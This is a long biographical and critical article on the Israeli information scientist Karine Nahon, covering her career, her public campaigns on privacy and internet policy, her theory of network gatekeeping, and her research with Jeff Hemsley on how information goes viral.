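# Karine Nahon: career and work of an Israeli information scientist

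## Education, university posts and public roles

Karine Nahon is an Israeli information scientist, a scholar of how people produce, organise, pass on and use information. She focuses on power, studying who controls information as it moves through networks and how some of it spreads so fast. She is dean of the Sammy Ofer School of Communication at Reichman University in Herzliya, Israel, and heads the Data, Government and Democracy program at its Lauder School of Government, Diplomacy and Strategy. She is an associate professor. Reichman University's *Professor Karine Nahon* lists three connected areas of her research: network gatekeeping and the politics of information, the challenges democracy faces in the information age, and the virality of information.

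Much of Nahon's career has been outside universities. She was president of the Israel Internet Association, spent ten years fighting a national biometric database, and sat on a public committee that reviewed Israel's election law. She also chaired a national subcommittee on the ethics and regulation of artificial intelligence, and after the attacks of 7 October 2023 she led a volunteer search for the missing.

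### Two surnames

Nahon published as Karine Barzilai-Nahon until the beginning of 2011 and has published as Karine Nahon since, so a search for her papers needs both names. The publication list in her curriculum vitae (Nahon, 2020) has the longer surname on a paper about political blogs for the Hawaii International Conference on System Sciences in January 2011, and the shorter one on two papers for that year's iConference, a meeting of information schools.

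Her change of surname from Barzilai-Nahon to Nahon roughly coincided with a shift in her main subject from gatekeeping to virality. She published her theory of gatekeeping as Barzilai-Nahon, including a 2008 article in the *Journal of the American Society for Information Science and Technology* and a long literature review in 2009. She used Nahon for *Going Viral*, the 2013 book written with Jeff Hemsley, and for most of her papers on virality. At least one study exists under both names. "Fifteen Minutes of Fame", about blogs and viral political information, appeared under the old name at an Oxford conference in September 2010 and under the new one in the journal *Policy & Internet* in 2011. A catalogue search for "Nahon, Karine" alone can therefore miss most of the gatekeeping theory that her later work builds on.

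### Tel Aviv

All of Nahon's degrees come from Tel Aviv University. Her first two were in computer science and political science, the latter with highest honours in 1997. In 2000 she took a master's degree, again with highest honours, in the management of information systems, a business-school subject about how organisations use computing. Her master's thesis, "Information and Power: Theory and Practice", combined her two undergraduate subjects. She did her doctorate between 2000 and 2004, with a dissertation on "Gatekeepers and Gatekeeping Mechanisms in Networks". Both terms recur in the theory she published four years later, which therefore has its origins in a business-school dissertation.

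From 2002 to 2004, Nahon coordinated Israel's national committee on communication and informatics for UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency. In December 2003 she was an Israeli delegate to the World Summit on the Information Society in Geneva, the first of two rounds of a United Nations meeting. For the second round, in Tunisia in 2005, she was academic director of the Israeli delegation and was responsible for three of its sessions, on children and technology, digital inclusion and electronic government.

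This early work centred on the digital divide, the gap between people who have access to computers and the internet and people who do not. Nahon organised a conference in Tel Aviv in 2003 on whether the internet would promote equality in Israel. In March 2004 she and Amir Etzioni submitted a white paper on the Israeli divide to the parliamentary subcommittee on the internet, and that October she sent the subcommittee another, comparing computer and internet access in schools. In a 2004 workshop paper, she, Sheizaf Rafaeli and Niv Ahituv proposed a comprehensive index for measuring such gaps. The workshop's organisers chose the paper as one of three to go forward to the journal *The Information Society*. Nahon's article on measuring digital divides, "Gaps and Bits", appeared there in 2006.

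### Seattle

In 2004 Nahon joined the Information School of the University of Washington, in Seattle, as an assistant professor. The school promoted her to associate professor in 2010, a post that Reichman University describes as tenured and that she held until 2016. From 2004 to 2010 she also advised the science and technology committee of the Knesset, Israel's parliament.

Her research in these years went beyond the two theories she is now cited for. With Jochen Scholl she compared electronic government with electronic commerce and asked what each could learn from the other. The last paper in that series, "Siblings of a Different Kind", won an award for interdisciplinary or innovative research at a 2010 conference on electronic government. With Robert Mason she studied how executives see the generation that grew up online. With Izak Benbasat and a different third author each time, she wrote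 two papers on what leads ordinary users, rather than professional designers, to make web content accessible to people with disabilities. In 2005 she and Gad Barzilai published "Cultured Technology", an article on the internet and religious fundamentalism.

At Washington, Nahon directed the Center for Information & Society from 2007 to 2009. She lists two grants from the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation in that period, one of $3 million for work on public access to information technology in selected countries and one of $1 million to build up the center. The $3 million grant is by far the largest in her funding record, but a colleague, Chris Coward, was the principal investigator on both. From 2008 to 2014 she also directed retroV, a lab for research on the virality of information. Google gave $30,000 for a project on virality that she led from 2010 to 2012. The U.S. National Science Foundation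 then awarded $997,118 for tools and models to study the effects of social media, with Nahon as one of the principal investigators.

Hemsley and Shawn Walker, who worked with her on viral information, were both doctoral students she co-supervised. She also chaired the twelfth annual conference of internet researchers in 2011 and, from 2013 to 2019, the digital and social media track of the Hawaii conference.

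An older University of Haifa biography, *Prof. Karine Nahon*, overstates her output by crediting her with more than 80 research papers in leading journals. Her own list in January 2020 contained one book, 13 refereed journal articles, five book chapters and 40 conference papers, 59 in total. The count passes 80 only if it also includes panels, posters and reports to government. Conference papers carry more weight in information science than in many other fields, so the lower total does not reflect badly on her, though her journal record is small.

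### The return to Israel

Nahon returned to Israel gradually. She taught at the University of Haifa in summer 2007 and at Tel Aviv University in summer 2008. From 2011 to 2013 she was an adjunct associate professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, where she also directed the Asper Center for Entrepreneurship. In 2014 she became an associate professor at the Lauder School of the Interdisciplinary Center (IDC) Herzliya, now Reichman University.

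From 2014 to 2016 Nahon held professorships in both Seattle and Herzliya, and *Karine Nahon*, a 2015 speaker's biography from Utopia Festival, lists both. Descriptions of a dual professorship still circulate, but they are accurate only for those years. In 2016 she gave up the regular post in Seattle for an affiliate one, which was more an honorary tie than a job, and added an appointment in the communication school at Herzliya.

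Around the time of the move, Nahon turned to open government data, meaning official records that a public body publishes in a form anyone can reuse. Her main collaborator was Alon Peled, with whom she later supervised a doctoral student at the Hebrew University. In 2015 they published a conference paper comparing the American and British models of open data as means of holding government to account, and another, "Data Ships: An Empirical Examination of Open (Closed) Government Data", whose title suggests some scepticism about how open the data was.

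A third study that year, co-written with Jennifer Shkabatur, looked at cities rather than states. "Open Government Data Heartbeat" examined how committed cities were to opening their data. It won the best-paper award at an international conference on e-democracy and open government in Krems, Austria, and was then published in the conference's associated journal. IDC Herzliya later gave a $7,500 grant for further work on municipalities. In related public roles, Nahon sat on the board of Israel's Movement for Freedom of Information from 2009 to 2017 and was a member of the cabinet of the government's Chief Information Officer from 2011 to 2015. In 2017 she gave the opening lecture, on whether information and transparency can go together, to the officials responsible for carrying out a government resolution on open data.

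Reichman University now lists Nahon among its executives as a dean. She most likely took the post some time after 7 October 2023. *Prof. Karine Nahon*, a Cybertech Israel conference biography that covers her work after that date, describes her as head of the Data, Government and Democracy program and does not mention a deanship.

Reichman University's web pages are inconsistent about the rest of her present position. The staff page *Prof. Karine Nahon* has the deanship in its heading, but the older text below it still lists her as president of the Israel Internet Association and an affiliate of the University of Washington. The university's other profile is the better guide because it covers the events of 2023 and the prizes that followed. It lists her as a former president of the association and puts her time at the University of Washington entirely in the past.

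### The Israel Internet Association

The Israel Internet Association (ISOC-IL) is the Israeli chapter of the Internet Society, an international non-profit body. According to *Partner Karen Elburg Has Been Elected To The Board* (2019), a notice from the law firm Herzog published midway through Nahon's presidency, the association manages the registry for .il, the ending of Israeli internet addresses, and runs the Israeli Internet Exchange, where separate networks pass traffic to one another. In 2022, ISOC-IL also researched the legal, social and educational sides of Israelis' digital lives, maintained a public database, and argued for the interests of internet users. The association is unusual in both operating part of the network and lobbying over the rules for it. It could reasonably count as a gatekeeper, a subject of Nahon's own research.

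Nahon had worked with ISOC-IL since 2003, when she joined a task force on network skills, and some of her most direct interventions in lawmaking came through the association. In 2007, when the Knesset was considering a bill to restrict children's access to websites, she wrote two white papers for parliamentary committees, one of which compared how different countries regulate what minors can see. She also took a major part in ISOC-IL's campaign against the bill. In 2008 she and the association proposed to the Knesset that internet providers and content providers regulate themselves, which seems to have been meant as an alternative to legal restriction. By Nahon's own account the campaign succeeded, a claim she makes for no other campaign on her list.

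She joined the association's board in 2016 and became president in 2017. In a message to the Internet Society's other chapters, *Announcing the Internet Society’s new President & CEO*, Nahon (2018) congratulated the society's incoming head and signed as president of ISOC Israel. Bar-Ziv, a legal scholar at Sapir Academic College, became president in 2022, according to ISOC-IL's *Announcing the Election of Dr. Sharon Bar-Ziv, Danit Leybovich-Shati, and Yoav Wolf*, so Nahon's presidency lasted about five years. According to the same notice, the association's members vote every year, and its seven board members serve unpaid three-year terms. If terms were the same length in Nahon's time, two terms starting in 2016 would have ended in about 2022, consistent with the date Bar-Ziv became president.

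### The biometric database

Nahon's longest campaign was against the state's plan for a biometric database, a central store of bodily identifiers such as fingerprints and facial images. She dates the campaign from 2007 to 2017 and describes herself as one of the leaders, together with ISOC-IL and the Association for Civil Rights in Israel, of a social movement that aimed to stop the law in the Knesset.

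Much of her contribution was expert analysis. In 2009 she sent the Knesset's science committee and the justice ministry a white paper comparing biometric databases in different countries. In 2014 she, Jay Levinson and Avi Domb wrote a benefit-risk analysis of the Israeli scheme as part of a European research project on privacy and security. When the authority in charge of the database reported on its pilot period, Nahon and five others, including the cryptographer Eli Biham, wrote a critique that went through four versions in 2015 and 2016. She also petitioned the High Court of Justice against the database's deployment.

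Her list of lectures includes at least eleven on the subject between December 2011 and November 2017, to audiences ranging from a bar-talk series to the defence ministry's research and development agency.

The campaign failed in its stated aim of stopping the law. By March 2012 Nahon was speaking at a round table on the biometric database act, and by 2015 the state had an authority for the database and a completed pilot to report on. Ten years of technical criticism could still have delayed the scheme or changed its terms. Nahon seems to have taken the defeat with some humour. In November 2017 she told the story of the fight at "Fuck up nights", an event series in which speakers describe things that went wrong. Her chapter "The Politics of the Biometric Database" appeared in 2019 in a Hebrew collection on privacy and surveillance, edited by Michael Birnhack. She had been on one side throughout,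 so the chapter is best read as a participant's account.

### Election law and other public work

From 2015 to 2017 Nahon was a member of the Beinisch committee, a public committee that examined Israel's law on election propaganda, a term that here covers campaign messages of every kind. With Shira Rivnai-Bahir, one of her doctoral students, she wrote the committee's background report on the implications of social networks and the internet for such a law. In 2016 she also published two academic chapters on related subjects, "Where There Is Social Media, There Is Politics" and, with Sharon Haleva-Amir, one on how Israeli electoral politics had moved onto social media.

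She continued to work on elections after the committee had finished. Before the Israeli elections of 2019, she helped to organise a simulation of digital influence on public debate, and the main national bodies concerned took part. That year she also wrote an expert opinion on cameras at polling places for the Movement for Quality Government, a campaigning group she had recently joined. The movement submitted the opinion to the national election committee.

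Several of her other appointments concerned who may see or use information. She helped the health ministry define an ethical code for health information in 2016 and 2017, and sat on a committee about the secondary use of medical data (use for purposes other than treating the patient). In 2018 she served on a committee that examined the Government Press Office's rules for issuing press cards. She has been a member of the Supreme Archives Council since 2017. She also represented Israel on the United Nations Commission on Science and Technology for Development from 2009 to 2011.

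She also helped found two Israeli organisations, Privacy Israel and the Digital Rights Movement, and in 2013 joined the board of the Israeli chapter of Wikimedia, the movement behind Wikipedia. Wikimedia Israel had decided that July to open two board seats to people from outside its own community, to gain professional experience and contacts. Nahon had already written several papers with Jonathan Morgan and Mason on how Wikipedia's editors express and negotiate values.

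Between 2014 and 2019 Nahon lectured to the research division of military intelligence, the military censorship unit, the National Security Council and the high command of the police, mostly on power and the flow of information in social networks. In 2016 and 2017 she led a reform of the defence ministry's unit for commemoration and bereaved families, and wrote it a plan for dealing with social media. The state was seeking her advice while she campaigned for privacy and fought its biometric database. Critics could say that such an arrangement blunts independence, but her record on the database gives them little support, because she took the dispute to court and was still lecturing against the scheme in 2017.

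### Honours

Nahon has won most of her academic prizes for particular works. *Going Viral* won two awards in 2014, one from the Association for Information Science and Technology and one from *Choice*, the review magazine of the American Library Association's academic branch. She won Israel's Finkler Award for information in 2015 for her research on virality. Three of her conference papers, from 2010, 2011 and 2015, won best-paper awards. IDC Herzliya gave her its best-teacher award in 2019.

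*Forbes* placed her 24th among the 50 most influential women in Israel in 2017, and the business newspaper *TheMarker* placed her 78th among the 100 most influential Israelis in 2018. Both rankings came during her presidency of the internet association, in the years just after the biometric campaign and the election-law committee. They are some evidence of her visibility in Israeli public life, but very little evidence of the standing of her theories. She received her more recent honours, the Rappaport prize, a knighthood from the Peres Center and a Knight of Quality Government award, for the search for missing people in 2023.

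## How information is controlled in networks

Network gatekeeping is Nahon's theory of how people and institutions control information in networks, and of the power relations this creates. *Toward a theory of network gatekeeping* (Barzilai-Nahon, 2008) argues that researchers had long used gatekeeping as a convenient description of information control but had not developed it into a full theory for networks. Nahon introduced terms for identifying who controls what, and how. She also ranked the people subject to control by how much the controller has to take them into account.

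### The model it replaced

The psychologist Kurt Lewin developed the idea of gatekeepers in the 1940s, while studying how food reaches the family table. As Wallace (2017) recounts in *Modelling Contemporary Gatekeeping*, Lewin pictured food moving through channels that began at a shop or in a garden. Someone had to find the food, buy it and bring it home. Each decision opened or closed a gate to the next section of the channel, and whoever made the decision was a gatekeeper. Nahon told a conference in Milwaukee in 2009 that Lewin gave this role to the housewife, according to the media scholar Axel Bruns's notes on snurb.info (2009).

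In 1950 David White applied the idea of gatekeeping to newsrooms, where an editor selected a few of the day's stories and rejected the rest. In 1969 Abraham Bass distinguished the people who gather news from those who process it. In 1972 George Donohue and two colleagues broadened gatekeeping to include shaping, timing, withholding and repeating a message, as well as selecting it. In all these accounts, readers still only received what the gatekeepers passed on.

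The sociologist Michael Schudson made a different criticism in 1989, quoted in The Markaz Review's *The New Gatekeepers*. He thought the model treated information as "a pristine material that comes to the gate already prepared", when journalists and their sources make the news as well as sort it.

Nahon was more concerned with the people subject to gatekeeping. In *Fuzziness of Inclusion/Exclusion in Networks*, an article that revised her theory, Nahon (2011) objected that researchers usually treated these people as powerless. She argued that they may have power and alternatives of their own, and that "being a gated sometimes is a matter of choice".

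### Gates, gatekeepers and the gated

The part of the theory that Nahon calls identification consists of five terms. A gate is a point where information passes into or out of a network, or from one part of it to another. Gatekeeping is the control of information at that point, which includes adding, reshaping, delaying and displaying information as well as letting it through. The gated are the people or groups whose information is subject to this control. A gatekeeping mechanism is the tool or method used to control the information.

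A network gatekeeper is a person, organisation or government that can control information through such a mechanism and is free to choose how far to do so. A cable carries information, and stops carrying it when broken, but it is not a gatekeeper because it cannot choose.

Nahon's long 2008 list of gatekeeping mechanisms includes some that resemble a traditional editor's work, such as censorship (blocking, filtering and deleting) and tools for editing content. Many others steer people without refusing them anything. Search engines and links channel attention, personalisation changes what each user sees, and localisation adapts content to a language or country. The list also includes passwords, charges for joining or leaving a service, interface design, control of the underlying infrastructure, and regulation, which she set apart because it works through the other mechanisms.

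Gatekeeper and gated are roles, and the same organization can hold both. Nahon gives the example of a search engine, which is the gatekeeper when it ranks results for its users, who are the gated. When Google left neo-Nazi sites out of its German results to comply with local rules, the German state was the gatekeeper and Google was the gated. Nahon argued that even a government is gated in some of its dealings.

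### How much each of the gated matters

The other part of the theory concerns salience, the degree to which a gatekeeper gives priority to the claims of one gated party over those of another. Nahon traced salience to four attributes of the gated:

- political power in relation to the gatekeeper;
- the ability to produce information;
- a relationship with the gatekeeper, which she judged by how direct, reciprocal and enduring it is;
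- alternatives, meaning other ways to get or send the information.

If each of the four attributes is either present or absent, there are 16 types of gated, ranging from those with none of the attributes to those with all four. Newspaper readers in the 1950s had few or none of the attributes, because they could not publish, had no contact with the editor and could choose among only a few papers.

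Nahon predicts that the more attributes a gated party has, the more salient it is to the gatekeeper. Parties can also change type, so one that gains or loses an attribute should rise or fall in the gatekeeper's priorities.

Nahon wrote that a party is a gatekeeper only if it can control information in the particular setting and chooses to do so. Having all four attributes does not by itself make a gated party a gatekeeper. A rich, well-connected company that only posts on someone else's platform is still gated there.

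### An illustration: the small publisher

A hypothetical local news site gets nearly all its readers through one large social platform. It has almost no political power over the platform, which would lose little if the site left. It produces information, publishing several stories a day. Its relationship with the platform has lasted for years but is neither direct nor reciprocal, since it sends complaints through a web form and gets automatic replies, so a strict scorer would mark this attribute absent. It has no alternatives, so it would lose its readers if the platform lowered its ranking. Under strict scoring, the site scores one out of four, for producing information.

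Suppose the site now starts an email newsletter and half its readers sign up. This gives it an alternative to the platform for delivering some of its stories, so its score rises to two. Its political power and the stories its reporters write are unchanged, and the platform still doesn't answer its complaints. Nahon's theory implies that the platform should now give the site's claims more priority than those of an identical site without a newsletter.

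A platform with millions of accounts probably wouldn't notice. The publisher is more likely to change its behaviour, since it can now refuse terms it once had to accept. Nahon's 2011 revision handles this better than her original count, because in it she wrote that alternatives directly affect the balance of power between the two sides. She also insisted that an alternative must be practical to use, which would rule out a newsletter with forty subscribers.

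The publisher is now a gatekeeper for its subscribers, while also being subject to gatekeeping by the email companies whose spam filters sort its newsletter.

### How the theory grew

Nahon began publishing parts of the theory three years before the 2008 paper. She published a chapter called "Network Gatekeeping Theory" in a 2005 guide to theories of information behaviour, and several studies of online communities in 2005 and 2006, including one with Seev Neumann on how these communities regulate themselves.

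In *Cultured Technology*, Barzilai-Nahon and Barzilai (2005) examined how ultra-Orthodox Jewish communities in Israel use the internet. They identified four aspects of religious fundamentalism that the internet affects: hierarchy, patriarchy, discipline and seclusion. A "cultured technology" is one that a community reshapes to suit its way of life, while changing some of its customs to accommodate it. Nahon drew on this work in 2008 when she wrote about localisation and about communities as gatekeepers. Lewin's channel and White's newsroom both fit this case poorly, because control over information comes from within the group that uses it.

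Her 2009 literature review, "Gatekeeping: A Critical Review", covered eight fields, mainly in social science and management. In a later summary, she wrote that most authors acknowledged a relationship between gatekeepers and the gated, but few looked closely at whether it was reciprocal or how long it lasted. The gatekeepers in this literature were nearly always elites of some kind, such as journal editors, public relations staff who chose what to pass on, and law firms that decided which clients could meet which investors.

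According to Gnovis' *The Growing Power of Network Gatekeepers*, a post on a Georgetown University blog, Nahon also counted in 2008 how many articles in four leading communication journals mentioned gatekeeping. From 1995 to 2007, 98 of 2,796 articles did, or 3.5 per cent, and they used it as a metaphor rather than as a theory in its own right. The count supports her complaint that gatekeeping was undertheorised, at least in those four journals, but does not cover the other fields in her review.

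The 2011 article made the largest change. Nahon had first asked how gatekeepers treat the gated, but here she asked where gatekeepers come from. She answered that the gated "crown" them. Hundreds of millions of people chat and post photographs on Facebook for their own reasons, and together these acts make Facebook a gatekeeper. Facebook can then use the same habits for its own purposes. Nahon gave its privacy settings as an example. In 2005 Facebook showed personal information only to a user's friends and their networks, but by 2011 most features were open to everyone by default. Users' behaviour changed along with the settings.

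She called such gatekeepers "transient elites" because they depend on a crowd that may move on. The boundary between inside and outside a network also blurs, since people belong to many networks at once and may understand only some of what is shared in each. A post saying "it is a special moment" reaches all of a person's contacts, but only close friends know what it refers to.

Nahon also set out what she meant by power in an argument with the sociologist Manuel Castells. She thought his formal definition of power as influence over other people's decisions was too narrow, though she granted that the rest of his book went further. Microsoft influenced decisions when it bundled its browser with Windows. Twitter exercised power less obviously by limiting posts to 140 characters, which favoured reports of events in progress over long argument. Google Instant, a 2010 feature that showed results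 as the user typed, could alter what people wanted. As someone in Seattle typed "sand", they would see results for the Seattle Times, Safeway, the San Juan Island Chamber of Commerce and Sandra Bullock before any about sand.

The idea of crowning is more convincing than the claim that elites are transient. Nahon took the growth of Facebook and Twitter as a sign that users and owners were cooperating, but people also stay on a platform because everyone they know is there. She conceded as much when she wrote that strong control by gatekeepers can make moving between them "an impossible mission". Her evidence for transience came mainly from research on political blogs, a much less settled field than social networks. More than a decade after she described Facebook's crowning, Seuri and Ikäheimo (2022), in *Gatekeeping in the digital age*, still described digital platforms as having significant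 power over what information people receive. The best defence is that "transient" describes a role that lapses in some settings, such as when a government regulates the platform. That is true, but it is a much weaker claim than saying that users can remove elites from power.

"Where There Is Social Media There Is Politics" (2016), a theoretical chapter in a Routledge handbook on social media and politics, extended the argument to platforms in general. Nahon argues that they are never politically neutral, because their design and rules always favour some kinds of speech and some speakers. A sceptic could reply that if every design choice is political, the word no longer distinguishes a character limit from the quiet promotion of a candidate. Still, platforms do claim to be neutral, and researchers writing in TechCentral have since described how they use that claim to avoid accountability.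 Bruns, who co-edited the handbook, recalled on snurb.info (2026) that its first edition appeared when social media had a "potentially more positive role" in political debate, and Nahon's suspicion of platforms would surprise fewer readers now.

### Measuring and predicting

Some of the four attributes are easy to measure. A researcher could count the publisher's stories and work out what share of its readers come by other routes. Relationship is harder, because it can be high on one of directness, reciprocity and endurance and low on another, as it is for the publisher. Political power is the hardest, partly because Nahon's account of it includes shaping what people want. Much of this leaves no visible decision to record, and she admitted that it is hard to measure.

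A test of the theory can also become circular. If a researcher judges a party powerful because the gatekeeper listens to it, the gatekeeper's attention cannot then be evidence that gatekeepers listen to powerful parties. Researchers can avoid this within the theory by first scoring the attributes from independent evidence, then measuring salience through the gatekeeper's conduct, such as how fast it answers complaints or whom it consults before changing a rule.

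The 2008 version makes a testable prediction. Nahon would be wrong if platforms consistently gave no more attention to gated parties with three attributes than to those with one. But the prediction is coarse. In 27 of the 120 possible pairs among the sixteen types, both types have the same number of attributes, so counting attributes cannot rank them. For example, it does not rank a well-connected party with no alternatives against an unknown one with several.

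In the 2011 revision, Nahon stopped treating the attributes as equal and put the balance of power at the centre, with information production and alternatives directly affecting it. This is more realistic, but she gave no weights, so counting attributes no longer determines the order of salience, and there is no exact method to replace the count. Salience also involves attention, which may be hostile. Nahon noted that gatekeepers need the content users produce but must also watch that it does not threaten them, so a more salient publisher might get a better deal or might have its links buried. For now the theory classifies well but predicts only roughly. Its defenders can fairly answer that researchers can use a good classification to decide what to compare, which they could not do with the old metaphor.

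### Algorithms and later use

Lewin's housewife and White's editor decided case by case, whereas a ranking algorithm sorts millions of items that no person has looked at. Wallace counts such algorithms as gatekeepers, alongside journalists, individual amateurs and "strategic professionals" such as public relations staff. Wallace compares these four kinds of gatekeeper by their access to information, their criteria for selecting it and where they can publish it.

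Nahon's definition suggests instead that the company running an algorithm is the gatekeeper and the algorithm is its mechanism, because a program has no discretion. She used the term more loosely herself, sometimes calling search engines gatekeepers, but the stricter reading is better, partly because it makes clear whom to hold responsible. Wallace's comparison also supports it, since the organisation that governs the algorithm supplies both its sources and its criteria.

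Collective ranking is a harder case because no voter has much discretion over the outcome. Thousands of votes can put a Reddit post in front of a large audience, but a single vote changes almost nothing. Wallace borrows from Aaron Shaw the distinction between centralised gatekeeping, in which an authority decides, and decentralised gatekeeping, in which many small acts add up to a decision. Nahon's 2011 argument accounts for the decentralised kind rather well, since she had already described users' collective behaviour as becoming the gate. As Wallace also observes, the platform's owner still chooses how to count the votes, and so remains a gatekeeper.

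Nahon's theory identifies the company and the mechanism it uses to select items, but it cannot explain why a particular item rose, which is a technical question. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Algorithmic Displacement of Social Trust* describes selection on social media as a patchwork of automated systems and human decisions. When a system learns its ranking rules from users' clicks, even its engineers may be unable to explain a particular result.

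Wallace's broader criticism is that recent approaches, including Nahon's, each deal with one aspect of information control and remain isolated from one another. Nahon, however, set out to describe information control in general, whereas Wallace models only the spread of news. Even so, her theory has not unified the field. *Gatekeeping in the 21st century*, a review of 53 studies selected from 872, still found the approaches fragmented. Even in library science, which is close to Nahon's own discipline, Ojennus's *Modelling advances in gatekeeping theory for academic libraries* (2020) used the rival gatekeeping theory that Pamela Shoemaker and Tim Vos developed for journalism.

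The phrase "networked gatekeeping" also causes confusion because it has two uses. Wallace uses it for Nahon's theory, while Sharon Meraz and Zizi Papacharissi use it for what Diggit Magazine's *The algorithmic public sphere and democracy* describes as a process that crowdsources people to prominence. That process is similar to Nahon's concept of crowning but separate from it.

Researchers are still working on the questions she raised. *Contextual gatekeeping in a platformized news ecology* (2026) studies how audience engagement with particular news topics affects journalists' gatekeeping, so the reader at the end of White's channel now has a part in the selection. Potnis, Tahamtan and McDonald (2025), in *Negative consequences of information gatekeeping through algorithmic technologies*, reviewed 229 articles on harm to users from systems such as search tools, chatbots and the software banks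 use to make decisions. They found that such gatekeeping creates or deepens economic, social and information divides, as well as psychological and physical vulnerability. They advise users to be more alert and critical, but Nahon's four attributes suggest that alertness alone would change little for people who have no alternative to these systems.

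## How information goes viral: the research with Jeff Hemsley

Nahon's gatekeeping theory explained how people and companies control information, but not why a few items suddenly reach millions. She began studying that question in 2008. Her main partner was Jeff Hemsley, who did his doctorate at the University of Washington from 2009 to 2014 under Nahon and Robert Mason. Before his doctorate, he spent 15 years testing software and managing quality assurance at companies such as Autodesk and Symantec, according to Syracuse University's *Jeff Hemsley Named Interim Dean of the School of Information Studies* (2024).

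Hemsley is now an associate professor at Syracuse's information school, where he studies influence on social networks. He was its interim dean from July 2024 until May 2026, when Jeffrey Rubin took over (Loughlin, 2026, *Jeffrey Rubin to Serve as Interim Dean of the School of Information*).

### What counts as viral

Nahon and Hemsley set out their account of virality in *Going Viral* (2013). Hemsley told Salmons (2014), who interviewed both authors, that they had looked for a definition in earlier research and couldn't find one. The group's first attempt resembled those in marketing, with speed and reach as its main ingredients, and Nahon thought it was missing something. Their final definition has five conditions:

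- People pass the item on to one another through their own social networks. Nahon insisted on this social element, which rules out pure broadcasting.
- The thing that spreads is one specific item, such as a video, a photograph or a tweet.
- Many people forward it at about the same time, over a short period.
- It travels beyond the sharers' own networks into different and often distant ones.
- The number of people exposed to it accelerates sharply.

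Something can be very popular and still fail most of these tests. A televised cup final reaches millions at once, but from a single source. A song that friends recommend to each other for twenty years spreads socially, but too slowly. The definition also sets no minimum audience. Hemsley gave the example of a video with 5,000 views in indigenous communities of the American Northwest, which might matter more to them than "Gangnam Style", a Korean pop video with a billion views.

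This makes the definition useful for research on small groups, but hard to apply to borderline cases. It gives no figure for how short the period must be, how distant the networks or how sharp the acceleration, so two careful researchers could disagree about whether a video had gone viral. They would at least need to compare its spread with what is usual in that community.

Nahon and Hemsley also distinguish a viral event, the spread of one item, from a viral topic, which combines many items. Nahon's example of a viral topic was Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance, which produced some stories that went viral and many that didn't.

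Information went viral before the internet existed. After police in Montgomery, Alabama, arrested Rosa Parks in December 1955 for refusing to give up her bus seat to a white passenger, roughly 40,000 Black residents heard about a bus boycott by telephone, handbill and word of mouth and joined it, all within three days. Nahon and Hemsley argue that such events were once rare but are now constant, and that information can now reach as many people in minutes.

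### Gatekeepers and ordinary sharers

Nahon told Salmons that for an item to go viral, gatekeepers must promote it from above while people share it from below for their own reasons. *Going Viral* rejects the idea that viral items spread only because ordinary people like them. Susan Boyle's audition for *Britain's Got Talent*, which reached close to 100 million people in less than ten days, spread in both ways. A commercial television network had broadcast a professionally produced clip, and newspapers and large blogs then wrote about it. Individuals also sent it to everyone they knew, including one blogger who forwarded the link to her whole mailing list on women's issues.

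The news of Osama bin Laden's death in 2011 is a better example for tracing the process step by step. Just after midnight on 2 May, American helicopters flew into Pakistan. Sohaib Athar, an IT consultant in Abbottabad, tweeted that helicopters at that hour were unusual and possibly ominous. His tweet may have been the first public notice of the raid, but he couldn't have known what the raid was for.

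President Obama wanted to wait for DNA tests before announcing Osama bin Laden's death. His advisers warned that the story would get out anyway, and the White House scheduled a statement. Thirty-eight minutes after news of the planned statement, Keith Urbahn, chief of staff to the former defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld, tweeted that a reputable person had told him bin Laden was dead.

Few people followed Urbahn, but one of them, the *New York Times* journalist Brian Stelter, retweeted the message to his own network. From there it went viral, and Twitter users were discussing it before any news outlet or the president had confirmed it. The tweet meets all five conditions. It was one short message that people passed to each other quickly, it spread from a small political circle into networks that had no connection to Urbahn, and its audience grew suddenly.

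Nahon and Hemsley present the case as one in which people bypassed the usual gatekeepers, and they did bypass the White House and the television networks. But Urbahn had a well-placed source and Stelter worked for one of the world's most powerful newspapers, so control of information seems to have moved to different members of an elite more than it disappeared. This reading fits what Nahon told Salmons, that a gatekeeper's main role is now to connect one network to another, which is what Stelter did.

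The book is less convincing when it treats everyone who decides whether to forward something as a gatekeeper. Hemsley said that his 150 or so followers might never see a message unless he passed it on, so he has some control over whether it reaches them. But if every sharer is a gatekeeper, the force from above and the force from below differ only in degree. Nahon's earlier theory offers a way to restore the distinction, based on how much power each gatekeeper has and what alternatives the audience has.

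### What virality does to institutions

Nahon and Hemsley wrote that virality can both reproduce and change existing norms and institutions. They rejected the view that it is a "game-changer" that empowers the masses, and also the view that it is just another tool of the elites. They argued that in the protests of 2011, such as the Arab Spring and Israel's tent movement, virality spread word of injustice quickly and made institutions answer for what they did. They did not claim that it caused the protests, which grew out of older grievances.

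Nahon and Hemsley's main example is an incident at the University of California, Davis, on 18 November 2011, when a campus police officer, John Pike, walked along a line of seated Occupy protesters and pepper-sprayed them in the face. Photographs spread through social networks within seconds and soon reached the traditional media. By August 2012 Pike no longer worked for the university. Nahon and Hemsley had "no doubt" that viral images played a critical part in forcing the university to account for itself.

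That is plausible, though one case can't show what would have happened if only newspapers had covered the incident. The result was also more limited than the book suggests. The book says the university's board called for the chancellor, Linda Katehi, to resign, but the call came from the faculty association's board, and she stayed until 2016.

Virality can also harm individuals. In 2011 Alexandra Wallace, a student at the University of California, Los Angeles, posted a racist video about Asian students in the library. She took it down, but others had already copied it, and within days she had received death threats, apologised and decided to leave the university. Nahon also drew an ethical lesson for researchers. She told Salmons that anonymising data was the easy answer and that a person harmed by virality could not get their old life back.

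She also expected viral items to shape how later generations remember this period. In *New book 'Going Viral' explores nature, impact of Internet virality* (2013), she said they would probably last longer than other information. That depends on somebody keeping them, and Hemsley and two colleagues studied the decay of #BlackLivesMatter tweets in a 2023 paper whose title begins "This Tweet Is Unavailable".

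### Which blogs start the spread

Much of the book's theory came from the group's work on the 2008 American presidential election, when political videos on YouTube were still new and blogs were a main way people found them. In *Fifteen Minutes of Fame* (2011), Nahon, Hemsley and two other doctoral students, Shawn Walker and Muzammil Hussain, asked which blogs start the viral process and which only join it.

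Barzilai-Nahon, Hemsley and colleagues took 65 leading election videos that had gone viral between March 2007 and June 2009 and looked for every blog that linked to them. In an early version of the work, presented at Oxford, they counted 9,765 blogs and 13,173 posts. That averages about 1.3 posts per blog, so at least 65 per cent of the blogs posted only once.

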